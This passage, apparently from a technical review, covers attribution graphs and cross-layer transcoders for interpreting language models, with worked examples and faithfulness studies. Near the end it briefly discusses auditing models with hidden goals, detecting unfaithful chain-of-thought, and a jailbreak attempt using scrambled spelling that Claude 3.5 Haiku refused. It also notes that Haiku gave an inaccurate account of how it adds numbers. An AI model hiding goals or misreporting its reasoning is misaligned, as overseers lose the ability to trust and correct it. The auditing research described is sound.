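CLT features can write to many layers, which shortens the graph because models often amplify the same information in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. But a shorter path can hide steps that the model takes. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other. If the original model also works this way, the CLT graph doesn't show it.

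### A copy of the model for one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with the CLT's estimates in place of the MLP outputs, and attention works as before. Each error in the estimates changes the input to later layers, so errors build up. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 percent confident, which excludes the easiest tokens.

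A local replacement model matches the original model more closely on a single prompt. To build it, researchers run the original on that prompt and record its attention patterns and normalization denominators, along with the CLT's error y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ at every layer and position. The local replacement model reuses the recorded patterns and denominators, and adds each error to the CLT's estimate as a constant.

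Its activations and logits match the original's exactly on that prompt. Both models use the same token embeddings, attention patterns and normalization denominators, so the first MLP layer receives the same input in each. The features therefore take the same values as when the errors were recorded, and adding the error to the estimate gives the original output, ŷ₁ + (y₁ − ŷ₁) = y₁. The next layer then receives the same input too, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer up to the logits.

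This exact match is not evidence that the CLT is good. A local replacement model built from a CLT with no active features would match too, because the error terms would contain the whole output of every MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

### The weight of an edge

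The graph has a node for each token embedding, each active feature at each position, each error term and each of the most likely next tokens. An open-source version of the method, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95 percent of the probability. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

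Let s be a source feature with activation a_s, and let t be a target feature with preactivation h_t, the value that enters its JumpReLU. The edge from s to t has the weight

a_s · w_{s→t}, where w_{s→t} = ∂h_t/∂a_s

with the gradient stopped at every nonlinearity. Stopping a gradient means treating a quantity as a constant during the backward pass. Ameisen and colleagues do this for the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the MLP outputs. In terms of the CLT's vectors, the edge is

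a_s · Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ} · (J_ℓ e_t)

where ℓ runs from the layer of s to the layer just before t, d_{s,ℓ} is the decoder vector with which s writes to layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. The matrix J_ℓ adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. The contribution of a route through a head is proportional to the attention weight between the two positions. If no head carries information from s to t and the normalization factor is 1, J_ℓ is the identity matrix. The edge is then the activation times the dot product of the summed decoder vectors with the encoder vector. With only one decoder vector, this is the formula that Dunefsky and colleagues used.

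An edge is also computed as gradient × activation, but here the result is exact. It measures only the direct effect of a_s on one preactivation, h_t. Effects that pass through a third feature are counted in that feature's own edges, and the attention patterns and denominators are held constant. Only fixed matrices remain between a_s and h_t, so the derivative is the same for every value of a_s, and multiplying it by a_s gives the whole contribution. Attribution patching is only approximate because the effect it estimates passes through every nonlinear step on the way to the output, so the slope can change as the activation changes. Edges are exact for the local replacement model, but the original model may respond differently.

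Because h_t is linear in its sources, the incoming edges add up to it, apart from any biases. Ameisen and colleagues write the encoder without a bias and describe the preactivation as the sum of the incoming edges. (Their printed formula adds up the weights w without the activations, but the sum requires the products a · w.) The transcoders that Hanna and colleagues describe have biases in both the encoder and the decoder. A bias shifts h_t without depending on any source, so it has no edge. With biases, the edges add up to h_t minus the target's encoder bias and minus the contributions of earlier decoder biases and other constants in the model.

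The sum gives the feature's preactivation, not its activation, because JumpReLU sets any value below the threshold to zero. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to image-generating diffusion models, decomposes the preactivation for this reason. It notes that the result is informative even when the feature is inactive.

A single backward pass, starting from the target's encoder vector, gives all the edges into that target, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the logits and work backwards, processing the most influential unexplored features first.

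### A graph with five nodes

An invented example with a two-dimensional residual stream shows the calculation. The prompt is a single token with the embedding (1, 1). Attention adds nothing, normalization divides by 1, and there are no biases. Each of the two MLP layers has one active feature, P in layer 1 and Q in layer 2, both with a threshold of 1.

- P has the encoder vector (1, 1), so its activation is 2. It writes to layer 1 with the decoder vector (0, 1.5) and to layer 2 with (1, 0).
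- The true output of the first MLP layer is (1, 2). P's estimate is 2 × (0, 1.5) = (0, 3), so the error node holds (1, −1).
- Q has the encoder vector (0, 1) and reads the stream (1, 1) + (1, 2) = (2, 3), so its activation is 3. It writes to layer 2 with (2, 0), and the CLT reproduces that layer without error.
- The final stream is (2, 3) + 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (2, 0) = (10, 3). The logit is its dot product with (1, 0), which is 10.

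| Source | Edge to P | Edge to Q | Edge to logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Error node | – | −1 | 1 |
| P | – | 3 | 2 |
| Q | – | – | 6 |
| Sum | 2 | 3 | 10 |

Q reads the stream before layer 2 writes to it, so the edge from P to Q uses only P's first decoder vector and is 2 × (0, 1.5) · (0, 1) = 3. Both decoder vectors reach the logit, so the edge from P to the logit is 2 × (1, 1.5) · (1, 0) = 2. Each column adds up to the target's preactivation, or to the logit in the last column. If Q had an encoder bias of −1, its incoming edges would still add up to 3, but its preactivation would be 2.

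The edges into Q predict its preactivation exactly for any activation of P. If P falls from 2 to 0.5, Q's preactivation becomes 1 − 1 + 0.75 = 0.75, which is below the threshold, so Q switches off and the logit drops to 2.5. A linear calculation along the edges through Q would have predicted a logit of 4. So even in the local replacement model, a path through another feature only estimates the effect of a large change.

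### Influence and pruning

To decide which nodes matter most, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. They put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. As in CAGE, the strength of a path is the product of the weights along it. A² adds up the strengths of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The total influence over all paths is

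B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The formula holds because multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels every term except I. The graph has no loops, so the series ends, in the example after A³. The table gives each entry of A followed by the corresponding entry of B.

| Target | Token | Error node | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
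| Q | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Logit | 0.1 / 0.78 | 0.1 / 0.22 | 0.2 / 0.56 | 0.6 / 0.6 |

P's influence on the logit is 0.2 directly plus 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 through Q, or 0.56 in total. The token and the error node have no inputs, so all influence starts from them and their shares add up to 1. Here 78 percent comes from the token and 22 percent from the error node, which represents what the CLT did not reproduce.

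Influence measures how much a node is involved in producing the logit, but not whether the node raises or lowers it. The error node adds 1 to the logit directly, but it also lowers Q by 1, which reduces the logit by 2. Removing the node would therefore raise the logit by 1. The influence score adds the sizes of the two effects instead of letting them cancel.

A node's score is its entry in the logit's row of B. If there are several logits, the score is the average of the node's entries in their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. (The published pseudocode multiplies B by the probabilities from the other side, which would give every node a score of zero.) The algorithm keeps nodes from the highest score down, stopping before their combined share of the total would exceed a threshold. In the example, the scores add up to 2.16, of which the token has 36 percent, Q 28 percent, P 26 percent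 and the error node 10 percent. A threshold of 0.9 keeps the token, Q and P, which together have just under 90 percent, and removes the error node. The default threshold of 0.8 would also remove P, but a real graph has far more nodes, so each has a much smaller share.

The algorithm then renormalizes the remaining edges and scores each one by its share of the target's input, multiplied by the target's influence. By default, it keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for about 98 percent of the total score.

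Real graphs need this pruning because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The default settings used by Ameisen and colleagues typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by only 20 percent. The table shows the effect of the node threshold for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes.

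| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers simplify them by grouping features with similar roles into supernodes. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treated them as one. They group features by hand because no automatic method they tried worked in every case, so the simple diagrams in their papers depend on human judgment as well as computed edges.

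### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because researchers can check what a feature responds to on every problem in a chosen range. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted which prompts activated each feature at the equals sign. They then built the attribution graph for "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku correctly completes with 95.

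The graph contains parallel paths. In the ones-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for adding 6 and 9, which activates features for sums ending in 5. In the least precise magnitude path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. Another path estimates the magnitude more precisely. The magnitude and the ones digit are combined in features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

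The lookup step is necessary because a preactivation is a sum. Suppose a feature receives only u(a) + v(b), one term from each operand, and should be active exactly when a + b = 5. It has to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between reading the two numbers and representing their sum. The lookup features provide this step, each for a limited set of input pairs.

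To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues intervened in the original model. They multiplied the activations of one supernode by −1, held the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer at the resulting values, and recomputed the later layers with the attention patterns frozen. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 shut down the ones-digit path but left most of the magnitude path intact, changing the model's answer from 95 to 98. Suppressing the low-precision magnitude features weakened the magnitude path but did not affect the ones-digit path.

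The answer 98 has the ones digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. By that logic, suppressing the 9 should give the ones digit of 6 + 6 and the answer 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the exact digits. But in both cases only the ones digit changed, not the tens digit, which supports the claim that separate paths handle the two digits.

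A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence about the lookup feature itself. It reports that the feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text with no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model predicted that year. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 features with features for 9 + 9, the prediction became 1998, whose last digit matches that of 9 + 9 = 18.

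The graph also differs from the model's own explanation. When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku produced 95 in that version of the question and found the same kinds of features as before, with no sign of carrying.

Labels can be wrong even for features this simple. Before they had plots of all 10,000 problems, Ameisen and colleagues mistook a 6 + 9 feature for one that represents sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed it in their examples. They expect such errors to be worse for features related to refusing requests, for which no complete set of inputs exists.

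A graph for 36 + 59 does not directly show how the model adds other pairs of numbers. To look for a more general mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues examined the fixed weights between features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Most of the connections made sense, leading from features for single numbers to lookup features, then to features for sums. Fixed weights among all features are much harder to interpret, because many large ones connect features that are never active together.

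The lookup tables may also be partly a product of the transcoder. In a joint report, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen cite evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Transcoder training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not preserve geometry, so it can "shatter" such a structure into separate features for different combinations of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues think the lookup-table and helix accounts largely describe the same computation, but they accept that CLT features may not be the simplest way to divide it up.

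### Training cost and open tools

Researchers can use one CLT for any number of graphs, but training it takes a lot of computing power. Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much for two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 |

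The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 16 billion tokens. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has as many encoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, but it has more decoder parameters by a factor of about half the number of layers. Storage can also be a problem. According to the joint report, the activations for a billion tokens from all layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take up more than 130 terabytes.

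Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs performed as well as or better than per-layer transcoders for the same training compute. The joint report supports this for GPT-2, where CLTs generally did better even with the same number of parameters, though per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. The rest of the method works with either kind of transcoder.

Anthropic released the method as open-source software on May 29, 2025, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library through the company's fellowship program, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website for building graphs without writing code. The first release used per-layer transcoders, and version 0.2.0 added support for CLTs, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research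 group, released a separate implementation. By the time of the joint report, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat an experiment from the companion paper. Given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma 2 2B answered "Austin" with a probability of 44 percent, and the graph contained features for Texas. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original activation. "Sacramento" became the top answer, at 30 percent. The result supports the idea that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, although the changes were far larger than switching the Texas features off and the California features on.

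By November 2025, Hanna and colleagues had tested the *circuit-tracer* library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The documentation for version 0.5.0 lists transcoders for models with up to 27 billion. Other additions address the frozen attention patterns, which show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explained attention patterns through interactions between features and added these explanations to the graphs. In 2026, Neuronpedia introduced a tool that traces attention in open models.

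## Do attribution graphs describe the original model?

An attribution graph is exact for the local replacement model, even if the transcoder is poor. Only experiments can support the further claim that the original model computes its answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues call this property mechanistic faithfulness, and they measure it by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects.

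### How much the features reproduce

The largest CLT for the 18-layer research model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 21.7 percent. Errors also build up across layers, and the 18-layer replacement model matched the original's top next token on only half of the test prompts. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) similarly found that an image model's performance stayed close to normal when the CLT replaced only late MLP layers but dropped when it replaced all layers at all positions.

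A graph's replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. It was 0.78 in the five-node example. For a real prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Even with the CLT, 39 percent of the influence came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The completeness scores were much closer, 0.80 and 0.78, because completeness gives partial credit for each node's inputs, whereas a single error node early in a path lowers the replacement score for the whole path.

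### A shorter path than the model's own

A transcoder with no reconstruction error could still work differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues raise this concern about the Copenhagen prompt, where the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph may leave out steps that the model takes. The average path length was 2.3 in that graph, compared with 3.7 in the graph for per-layer transcoders.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reproduce a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them. In a hypothetical model with three MLP layers, layer 1 writes the value 1 along a direction u when the text mentions Copenhagen. Layer 2 copies the value from u to another direction, v, and layer 3 copies it from v to w, which raises the logit for "Denmark". A single CLT feature that reads the token in layer 1 and writes to all three layers can reproduce every layer's output, so the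 error nodes are zero and the graph shows one step from the feature to the logit. Deleting layer 2's output stops layer 3 of the original model from writing to w, but the CLT feature still writes to it. Per-layer transcoders would give a chain of three features and correctly predict the effect of the deletion.

### Predicting the effects of ablations

To test the graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the original model's output probabilities changed. The best predictor of the size of this change was a feature's total influence on the logit, summed over all paths. Its direct edge to the logit was the second best, and its activation alone was the worst. Activation can be measured without a graph, so the result shows that tracing the connections adds information.

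They also compared each feature's influence on later features with how much ablating it changed those features' activations, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Influence scores have no sign, so the comparison used the absolute size of each change. The correlation therefore shows that the graphs identify fairly well which features affect which, but it does not test whether they get the sign of the effect right.

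In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues changed the activations at one token position in both models, then subtracted the unperturbed activations to see how the change spread. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. An appendix gives a range of 60 to 80 percent for the similarity. The figures of 0.8 and 0.4 are consistent, because if the two changes have equal length, the squared error divided by that length squared is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

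The discrepancies grew over later layers. The predicted direction of the change became less accurate gradually, but the predicted size could become badly wrong, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the cause. In the local replacement model, a change that doubles the whole residual stream also doubles the next layer's input, whereas in the original model normalization divides by the new size, so the input stays the same.

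Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine scores, so the problem is not specific to CLTs. The test also froze the attention patterns in both models, so it did not measure any error from attention shifting in response to the change.

### What steering can confirm

The case studies rely on simpler evidence from steering experiments like those on 36 + 59. Part of their agreement with the graph is automatic, because if feature A writes along the direction that feature B reads, removing A's contribution lowers B's preactivation by the weight of the edge, whatever else the model does. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that when attention is frozen, steering is "nearly forced" to confirm direct effects. Confirmation is guaranteed if the intervention extends up to B's layer.

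If the graph has a path from A through B and C to a word, suppressing A will weaken B whether or not the graph is right, so only the responses of C and the word's logit can be evidence against the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat effects on the model's output as the most important evidence.

The researchers also had some freedom in running these experiments. They usually steered whole groups of features, tried several layers as the end point of the intervention and used the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the answer, so they had to push them to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues describe the resulting validation as very coarse. However, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of steering, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

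Lindsey and colleagues also selected the examples they published. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and say that even these studies capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### What frozen attention hides

Some graphs don't explain the model's answer even though every edge is correct. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the earlier mention to the "Sally" logit. This shows that attention heads copied the name, but not why they attended to that word, because the graph is computed with attention patterns held fixed.

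The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, without showing how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this gap made the graphs essentially useless.

Kamath and colleagues filled in part of what was missing. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the residual stream at two positions, the query position q, which looks for information, and the key position k, which it may attend to:

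score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. If sparse autoencoders split each vector into features, with activations aᵢ and directions vᵢ at the query and bⱼ and uⱼ at the key, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (vᵢᵀ W uⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

If a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3 and vᵢᵀ W uⱼ is 0.5, the pair contributes 3 to the score. Ge and colleagues had split attention scores in a similar way in 2024.

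To use these scores, researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoided this growth by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the edges then pass through the original MLP layers, so an attribution may hold only for the prompt being studied, which is the problem that transcoders were meant to solve.

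For the Aunt Sally prompt, the new graphs showed two steps. First, heads at the first "Sally" attend to a title before the name and record that the previous word was "Aunt". Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by removing the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of the important heads, about 3 to 10 percent of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

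For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features that mark an answer as correct. Steering experiments that weakened these features on option B and strengthened them on A or C supported this explanation.

The method explains attention scores, but a head's attention pattern depends on how the scores compare across positions. If a pair of features adds 3 to the score at every position, the softmax leaves the pattern unchanged, so a large contribution can have no effect. Kamath and colleagues can look at the scores for competing positions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also left open how word order affects the result, for example when a text names several aunts.

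### Features that switch on or off

Attribution graphs normally include only features that are active on the prompt, although an inactive feature can be just as important. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. To find the "can't answer" features, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

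An intervention can also change which features are active. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often this happens in small Pythia models. Most of the autoencoders used a TopK rule, which keeps the k highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero. In the main pair, each autoencoder kept 16 of 32,768 features. Li set one active feature to zero and recomputed the features at the next layer. Across five public pairs of autoencoders, the set of active features changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases.

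Suppose the rule keeps the two features with the highest scores. Three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, and an intervention lowers the second score to 2.8. The autoencoder then drops the second feature and keeps the third, so the activations change from (5, 3, 0) to (5, 0, 2.9). A standard graph does not update the selection and predicts (5, 2.8, 0). Although it predicts every score correctly, its error is 97 percent as large as the true change in activations.

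Li's remedy, the margin graph, applies the predicted change to every feature's score, including those of inactive features, and then selects the top k again. The table compares the two graphs. The first three rows give the median error in the predicted activations relative to the true change, so predicting no change would give an error of 1. The last row gives the average error in predicting how the intervention affects the model's preference for the correct verb form.

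| | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, feature set to zero | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK, feature reduced by a tenth | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| ReLU, feature set to zero | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| Change in the model's output (logits) | 0.146 | 0.285 |

The standard graph works well for small changes and for ReLU autoencoders, where a feature's activation rises continuously from zero. Its large errors come from the jumps that TopK produces. The CLTs used by Ameisen and colleagues have a similar jump at the JumpReLU threshold, but Li did not test them.

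In the last row, the margin graph predicts the model's output worse, even though it predicts the features much better. Predicting no change at all would have given an error of 0.237, which is also lower than the margin graph's. When one feature replaces another, the autoencoder's output moves 1.25 to 1.72 times as far as the model's actual activation. The reconstruction error normally changes too and cancels the excess, but Li's test held that error fixed. This suggests that many of the switches between features reflect the autoencoder's selection rule more than anything that happens in the model. The output test covered only one task and one pair of autoencoders.

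Li also found that graphs depend on the autoencoder's training run. Li expressed the graph from one run in terms of the features from another. Using all of the second run's features captured 85 percent of the original graph's squared size, but using only the active ones captured 47 percent. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff, which one autoencoder had kept and the other had not.

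Rerunning the model gives the exact answer for a single intervention and is faster than using the margin graph. Even for 48 interventions at one position, the margin graph took 3.5 times as long as rerunning the model for all of them on an Nvidia A100.

### A replication with poems

In Lindsey and colleagues' best-known case study, Haiku completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. They took this as evidence that the model plans its rhymes, although they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

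Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this experiment exactly, because neither Haiku nor its CLT is public. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried a similar intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme, intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. In six of them the intervention worked best at the last token before the rhyming word, and in the seventh it worked best one token earlier. One would expect this pattern if the models selected the rhyme only just before producing it.

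Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, not from attribution graphs, so the search may have missed features that represent a plan. Another test avoided this problem by using no features. Jacopin copied the whole residual stream at the line break, in every layer, from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention.

These results do not refute the original finding, and Jacopin does not claim that they do. The models tested were far smaller than Haiku. According to Jacopin, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reproduced rhyme planning in open Qwen3 models and argues that planning appears as models grow. Together, the two studies suggest that not all language models use this mechanism, but they do not show how accurately the graph describes it in Haiku.

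### A comparison without graphs on an image generator

*DifFRACT* tested whether using a graph to choose which features to change works better than using a simpler method, which none of the tests above did. It used FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that tends to draw a red stop sign even when the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red regions along with three other features, and compared several ways of choosing those three. For each method, one person judged 240 images from eight prompts without knowing which method had produced them.

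| How the three extra features were chosen | Requested colour (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| Most distinctive compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| Attribution graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

The graph produced the right colour more often than the next best method, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also destroyed the object less often. It lost the object in all 30 images for one prompt, a blue strawberry, but in only about 3 of the other 210. On two other image generators, with a vision-language model as the judge, the graph had a larger lead in producing the right colour, at 82 to 63 percent and 66 to 41 percent.

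These graphs were also far from complete. In the part of the network that processes the image, other features accounted for 46 percent of a feature's preactivation and error nodes for 30 percent. In the part that processes the prompt, other features accounted for 84 percent. The graphs were still useful for choosing interventions, which doesn't require a full account of how the model produces an image.

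### Checking reasoning and auditing models

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used attribution graphs to check a model's chain of thought, or written reasoning. They built a graph for each reasoning step in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from properties of the graph, such as the number of active features and how densely they are connected. On arithmetic problems, the classifier had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best method that did not use graphs. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the scores were 0.70 and 0.63. To catch 95 percent of the wrong steps in GSM8K, the classifier would also flag about 80 percent of the correct ones.

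The patterns were specific to each task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on GSM8K, lower than the best method that didn't use graphs. The connections between features contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues left out all measures of the graph's shape, the arithmetic score fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. Leaving out the statistics on individual features' activations and influence lowered it to 0.88.

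In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied too early, computing 7 × 14. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced it to a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. This shows the feature mattered in the model they studied, but they had already replaced its MLP layers with transcoders, so the experiment did not test the original model.

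A chain of thought can also be correct without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built graphs for a few informative words in each sentence and trained a system to compare them with the model's representation of the written text. A large mismatch counted as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the system was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for Zhao and colleagues' method and 61 percent for a language model acting as judge. But the correct labels came from people looking for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. The graphs therefore help predict those people's judgments, which is weaker evidence than an intervention on the model would provide.

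Lindsey and colleagues also see a use for their methods in auditing models for worrying behaviour before or after release. They report that these methods can sometimes reveal concerning reasoning that a model's responses do not show, and one of their case studies examines a model with hidden goals. Haiku's false account of how it adds 36 and 59 is a harmless example of a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its response.

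Auditors often need to study unusual prompts, on which transcoders are likely to perform worst. In one test, a user asked Haiku to write password-stealing software and disguised the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

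## Randomized baselines for features and circuits

In the 2018 tests, researchers randomized a network's weights and checked whether its saliency map changed. Researchers have since tried similar checks on sparse autoencoders and compared circuits with randomly chosen ones. No published study appears to have built attribution graphs for a randomized model.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

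Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used four versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a copy with random numbers in place of all the weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
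- a similar copy that kept the trained token embeddings and output matrix
- the model as it was before training began

In the control, the trained model received a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

To score a feature, a language model read passages that activated the feature and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in passages activated the feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUCs for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider in the smallest models, where the randomized versions scored lower. Reconstruction measures were also similar in many settings.

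Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate the trained models from the random ones, the entropy −Σ pₜ log pₜ of each feature, where pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed lower in the random ones, so the random models' features mostly detected one token or a few.

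Single-token features are easy to explain, which helps account for the high scores. "The word 'bank'" describes a feature that responds only to that word nearly perfectly. A random transformer can support such features because random weights can preserve the sparse structure of the input. If the input is x = Dz, where z has few nonzero entries, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are active. In small artificial examples, random layers even made some data look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributes in real transformers.

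The identity of the words survives here, much as the outline of a bird survived in the 2018 image maps from random networks. Heap and colleagues note that their result does not show that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. They also cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

Some interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring procedure, according to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, likewise point out that such scores depend on both the quality of the explanation and the interpretability of the feature. This is a reasonable defence of the features, but it also makes a high score weak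 evidence in their favour. The human ratings that Marks and colleagues collected don't settle the matter, because the only comparison was between features and neurons from the same trained model.

### Random features in a trained model

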